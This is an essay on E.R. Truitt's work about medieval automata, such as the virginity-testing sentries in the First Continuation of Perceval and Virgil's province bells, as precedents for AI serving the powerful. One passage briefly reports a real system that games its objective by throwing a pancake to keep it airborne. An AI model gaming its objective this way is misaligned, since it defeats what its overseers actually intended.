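The analogy is weaker on trust. Engineers can test a digital system on thousands of cases, change it and test it again, and a regulator can demand its records. Testing and records don't make the system trustworthy, and developers often can't explain why a large model gave a particular answer, but people can base their trust in it on some evidence. Aquinas had no comparable way to examine a demon. He also didn't think people should look for a benevolent one, because he had concluded that any spirit willing to help a magician was bad.

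The comparison with demons fails more seriously on blame. A demon is itself to blame for what it does, because it has a will that no human gave it, whereas a bank's software was designed by people and the bank chose to use it. Calling the software a demon could make it easier for the designers and the bank to shift the blame onto somebody else, as Augustine accused demons of doing.

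## Artificial guards and servants in the service of power

According to Davidson's account of Truitt's chapter, the machine sentries that keep commoners out of a knight's pavilion also raise an alarm if a woman who is not a virgin tries to enter. Davidson credits the scene to Chrétien de Troyes's *Perceval*, but it was written by one of the poets who continued the poem after Chrétien left it unfinished. Truitt (2010), in *Fictions of life and death*, places the sentries in the anonymous First Continuation, from about 1200. Her page reference confirms this, because she cites page 149 of the third volume of Potvin's nineteenth-century edition, where Chrétien's own text ends on page 47. A modern English translation of the whole cycle also presents *The First Continuation* (2015) as a separate work.

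Truitt says the tent belongs to Alardin, an "eastern" ruler, but *First Continuation*, a plot summary by Piercy and classmates for a university course, says it belongs to his sister. This correction doesn't affect Truitt's argument much. In the students' summary of the sequel, Alardin has just carried off a woman named Guinier, who had repeatedly refused to marry him, and a knight has rescued her. She and the knight then come to the tent, where the guards examine women's sexual history but none detects kidnappers.

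### What the guards look for

The sentries have to perceive a stranger's ancestry and past, which is far more than most guards in these stories can do. The golden archer in the French *Aeneid* only needs to detect moving air. Truitt explains that if anyone disturbs the tomb, the archer shoots out the glowing stone that lights it. Any visitor's breath would set it off, regardless of their rank or intent.

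At the tent, men must be noble and women must be virgins. Truitt connects these rules in her essay for general readers, where she links the sexual surveillance of women in medieval literature to worries about keeping noble blood distinct. If rank passes by birth, a nobleman's confidence in his heir depends on his wife's fidelity, so a test of chastity protects the same thing as a test of ancestry. This would explain why nobody tests the young men for virginity. The test benefits noble families, while women who fail it are exposed in public. Truitt also mentions an artificial musician, quite possibly one of these two sentries, whose music signaled to every visitor whether the woman coming in was a virgin.

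The four golden figures in the *Roman de Troie* inspect people already inside the Trojan court's Alabaster Chamber. Truitt told Omnia that two look like young women and two like young men, and that they monitor everyone's clothing, bearing, attitudes and even thoughts. They judge people by what suits a refined court, a much vaguer standard than noble birth. One of them signals to each person how to improve. The figures benefit courtiers by keeping them from embarrassing themselves, and rulers by preventing plots against them.

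Medieval legend also turned the Roman poet Virgil into a maker of marvels. In one story that Truitt retells, he carved a wooden statue for each province of the empire and gave each statue a bell that rang if its province threatened revolt. A bronze horseman then pointed towards the trouble. The statues let the emperor detect disloyalty at a great distance. But each bell covers a whole province, so it rings the same way for a governor's conspiracy as for a protest about taxes.

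### The argument from old wishes

Truitt's case goes roughly like this:

1. In medieval stories, artificial guards and servants enforce rules of rank, loyalty and sexual conduct for the powerful.
2. The powerful want them because they never tire, make mistakes or disobey.
3. The same wishes drive the use of AI now.
4. So AI is not new in purpose.

The three cases above support the first premise, but other automata of the period don't police anybody. In one romance, Tristan has goldsmiths make a moving copy of his absent lover, which he visits to kiss and talk to. Virgil's other inventions, as Gulizia describes them in Reviews in History, include a bronze fly that kept real flies away, a remedy for rotting meat and a defence for Naples against the ash of Vesuvius. The premise should therefore say only that medieval writers often gave automata the job of enforcing such rules, which is enough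 for Truitt's comparison.

Truitt points out that the powerful wanted perfect artificial servants because they never tire or err, nobody can bribe them, and they "do not complain of ill treatment, agitate for freedoms or better conditions". A master might complain of the opposite in human servants. She told Omnia that people imagined and built automata in societies where enslaved people worked as attendants, courtiers, soldiers and labourers.

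Al-Jazari designed wheeled figures that served wine or sherbet to a ruler's guests. Every ruler already had human servants, as Truitt notes, and a mechanical one was a way of showing off rather than a more reliable replacement.

Error is also much easier to rule out in fiction. A poet can declare that the sentries recognise noble blood, and then they never turn away a nobleman by mistake. A border agency that uses face recognition has no such guarantee and must decide what to do about the people its software misidentifies. So the medieval stories leave out the question of whether the machine is accurate, which is a large part of the current debate. But they are useful for thinking about the rule a machine enforces, because a reader can object to the sentries' rule even while accepting that they never make mistakes.

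The claim about the present needs the most support. In the passage that Henrickson quotes, Truitt writes that the desire for such machines "appears equally in the medieval period and in the now". "Equally" is hard to justify, since nobody has measured the desire in either period. Some current uses fit her description closely, such as software that monitors employees. But a student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem isn't using it as a guard, and has more in common with the scholars who hoped the *ars notoria* would teach them grammar in a month. Such uses belong to the "augmented" half of the chapter's title. They serve the person asking, although they also earn money for the company that runs the model.

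I think most readers would agree that the likeness supports a narrower claim, that people in authority who can imagine a machine that perceives and judges will want it to watch other people. They wanted this long before it was possible, so the desire can't have come from computers.

### Whether the courtiers mind

If the Trojan figures are collaborators, as Haniford suggests, statues and courtiers work together to make the court beautiful. *Fugitive Figures*, a study of automata in Old French stories, similarly describes some automata as "tutors in courtly behavior". The secret hand signals support this reading because they let a courtier correct a fault before anyone else notices, whereas the alarm at the tent publicly humiliates a woman.

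Truitt agrees that the courtiers gain, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Still, a courtier grateful for the signal can't stop the figures from inspecting his thoughts, and he has no say in the standard they apply. Collaboration is also open only to people who can correct their faults. A hand signal wouldn't help a commoner at Alardin's tent, because his birth disqualifies him.

In Haniford's other example, a machine exposes people without their cooperation. Alonso Tostado, a fifteenth-century Spanish theologian, described a metal head at Tábara that could identify any nearby Jew, "even if he was not known by anyone". Haniford compares this with preventative policing, which its promoters present as a public safety measure, and argues that imagined machines help make social classifications seem natural.

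Noble blood is no different from anyone else's, so no instrument could detect it. A story about a sentry that does detect it adds to Truitt's argument, because it makes rank look like a physical fact that a machine can register. The story supports the hierarchy even if nobody ever builds such a sentry, since a reader who enjoys the marvel has already accepted that noble blood is different.

### Whose wishes the stories record

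Most of this evidence is court poetry, so it is a poor guide to what medieval people in general wanted. Gulizia notes that the romances set in the ancient world reflect the courtly society of the twelfth century. Poets with noble patrons had good reason to describe machines that nobles would like. Villagers may have wished for machines that helped them against their lords, but patrons were unlikely to pay for poems about those.

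This is a problem for the claim that medieval people wanted what people want now. It is much less of a problem for the claim in Truitt's later essay that robots and AI "serve the interests of powerful elites", because court poetry is good evidence of what elites wanted. Haniford extends the evidence a little by using Tostado's head to show that such devices appealed to people outside the court, though a theologian was not an ordinary person either.

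The poets may also have used automata to think about their own craft. Collette (2024) argues this in *Le roman automatique*, a thesis on French romances of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Romance was a new kind of writing when automata became popular in it, and both were human creations of doubtful morality. Collette points out that these texts rarely describe a mechanism, and that the Old French word *engin* was closer in meaning to "stratagem" than to "device".

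Collette's reading has some merit, since a golden figure that adjusts everybody's manners does resemble an author managing characters. But it explains why a poet would include an automaton better than why the automaton should check for virgins. A poet who only wanted to reflect on artifice could have given the statue another task, such as juggling. A preoccupation with rank and inheritance explains the choice of virginity testing well.

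### Obedience without autonomy

Henrickson complains that the volume nowhere deals adequately with the intellectual autonomy of machines. She writes that its contributors always measure machines against human beings, and she wanted more attention to how machine intelligence might differ. The criticism is fair for the book as a whole but harder to apply to Truitt, because the poet gave the sentries no views on noble blood for a historian to report.

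The poet imagined a mind that could judge a stranger's ancestry but gave it no views about whether ancestry should matter.

Even a perfectly obedient machine may not give its owner control. Henrickson describes the volume's last chapter, in which Gabriel Recchia contrasts the rebellious robots of film and television with real systems that go wrong by following their instructions. One such system throws a pancake to keep it in the air as long as possible. The sentries, which in Truitt's 2010 account admit only virgin maidens and noble youths, could fail in the same way. If they took this rule literally, they would have to turn away King Arthur's queen, since she is married. The owner presumably wouldn't want that, so the fantasy of total control requires a machine that understands the intent behind his orders.

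### Truitt's later essays

In her essay for general readers, an excerpt from the book *The Love Makers*, Truitt argues that because robots and AI have long served the powerful few, people should challenge claims that they are innovations and will change society for the better. She adds that no technology is "revolutionary or transformative" if it strengthens those who already have power.

Truitt's claim seems too strong. An emperor who really owned Virgil's statues could crush every revolt before it began, and no province could ever win better terms by threatening one. His purpose would be as old as empire, but life in the provinces would become much worse. The claim is true if "transformative" means changing who holds power, which may be what Truitt intends. But it would be a serious mistake to conclude that AI controlled by a government must leave things much as they were.

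Truitt ends more hopefully, suggesting that older histories can help people imagine how robots and AI might "liberate the disempowered". None of her medieval examples liberates anyone, but it isn't hard to adapt one. If Virgil's bells hung in the provinces and rang whenever Rome was preparing to march, they would use much the same power to detect hostile plans, but would serve the provincials instead of the emperor.

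*Intelligent Artifice*, from April 2026, returns to liberation and to deception, a theme in Truitt's work since at least 2010. In *Floire et Blancheflor*, a French romance that she discusses in *Fictions of life and death*, a king in Muslim Spain objects to his son's love for a Christian prisoner because of her religion and social status. He sells her abroad, tells his son that she is dead and builds her a tomb containing marble statues of the couple, which kiss and declare their love whenever the air moves. The statues comfort the prince, but they also help his father deceive him and keep him from marrying beneath his rank, which shows that an automaton can enforce a social boundary even when it doesn't guard a door or judge anyone.

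Truitt also writes in the 2026 introduction that people have used automata to "test and assert" the limits of humanity. Asserting a limit is quite different from testing one, since someone who asserts it may have decided in advance where it should be. *The Human Soul and its Deceptions* (2026), an article published in the same journal ten days later, discusses a famous assertion by the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes that an automaton could never convincingly impersonate human intelligence, however lifelike it seemed. Chatbots that pass for people in conversation have since proved him wrong. More than four centuries before Descartes, the poet of the First Continuation imagined two automata that judged strangers better than any human doorkeeper.
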